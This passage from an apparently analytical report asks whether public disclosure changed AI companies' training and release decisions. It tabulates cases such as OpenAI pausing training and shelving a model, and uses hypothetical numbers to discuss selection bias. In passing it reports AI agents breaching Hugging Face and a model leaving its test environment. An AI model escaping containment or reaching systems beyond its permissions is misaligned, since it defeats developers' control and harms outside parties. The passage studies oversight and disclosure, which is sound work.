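| Anthropic pauses higher-risk training environments | The incidents themselves | Possible |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning for two weeks | The severity of the breach, and Astra's test results | Possible |
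| OpenAI restricts Astra's cybersecurity functions | Test results and a rule that could have been private | Possible |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Fear of another breach | Possible |
| OpenAI shuts down ExploitGym, July 20 | Its own security alert | None shown |
| Anthropic moves engineers to security, from April | Problems that staff had already seen | None shown |
| Anthropic closes the gap in its biological filters by April | Staff found it themselves | None shown |
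| OpenAI tells Australia about the Medicare access, September 10 | Not applicable: openness elsewhere did not bring prompt notice | None shown |
| Anthropic releases Fable 5 despite the misbehaviour it reported | Not applicable: the release went ahead | None shown |

Two of the three likely effects came from a report of an actual failure, which another developer read because the same failure might have happened to it. The third came from having to hand records to an outside reviewer. None came from a system card. In all three cases, the readers who influenced the outcome had technical knowledge and access to the relevant records, which customers and the general public lacked.

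The ratings of "possible" depend on how much weight one gives to a company's stated reasons. OpenAI's pause, for example, belongs under "none shown" if the two reasons the company gave were its only ones, but under "likely" if its managers were mainly worried about how the public, customers and officials would react to a second breach.

### Why the cases cannot give a rate

The one-quarter share in the table can't be generalized to all important decisions, because nobody knows how many decisions the two companies made in the same period, and the ones that became public are not typical. Suppose developers make 200 decisions a year about training, security and release, and disclosure changes 10 of them. Companies like to announce when they have been careful, so outsiders hear about 8 of those 10 but only 12 of the other 190. Disclosure would then seem to have changed 40% of decisions (8 of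 20), when it actually changed 5%.

The apparent rate could also be too low. Suppose disclosure changes 60 of the 200 decisions, mostly because managers quietly delay a model until they would be comfortable publishing its results. If outsiders hear about only 2 of those 60 decisions and 18 of the other 140, the apparent rate is 10%, while the true rate is 30%.

The twelve cases are also not independent. They involve two companies, and more than half followed from a single breach. If the agents had failed to get into Hugging Face, most of the cases in the table would not have happened, although the companies' attitudes to disclosure would have been much the same. Both companies also publish more than most of their competitors, so the cases provide little evidence about xAI or DeepSeek.

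Internal records could settle some of the doubtful cases. The date OpenAI's managers decided to pause training would show whether they decided before or after the company went public on July 21. Minutes from the meeting where GPT-6.1 Astra was shelved might show whether anyone asked how the results would look in a system card. If managers at either company rejected a proposal in June and accepted it in August, the messages in between might show why.

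Records of unpublicised failures would be even more useful. OpenAI could list every time a model left its test environment, how serious each incident was, whether outsiders found out, and how long work stopped. If work stopped for longer after public incidents than after equally serious private ones, publicity would be a likely cause. The July 5 compromise is only one private incident, and it differed too much from the later breach for a fair comparison.

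METR's agreement with Anthropic concerns four incidents, but it also covers records from outside the period in which they occurred and permits employees to share confidential information. Because it focuses on those incidents, it may reveal little about why Anthropic released one model and delayed another. To answer that question, a reviewer would need system card drafts and release meeting notes for both smooth and troubled releases.

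Such records can mislead too, because people who expect a court or a reporter to read their notes may write down only the respectable reasons. Routine entries made before anyone knows an event will matter are harder to shape this way. For example, anything the on-call staff wrote on June 27 about the reasons for their advice would probably be more informative than an explanation written after the breach.
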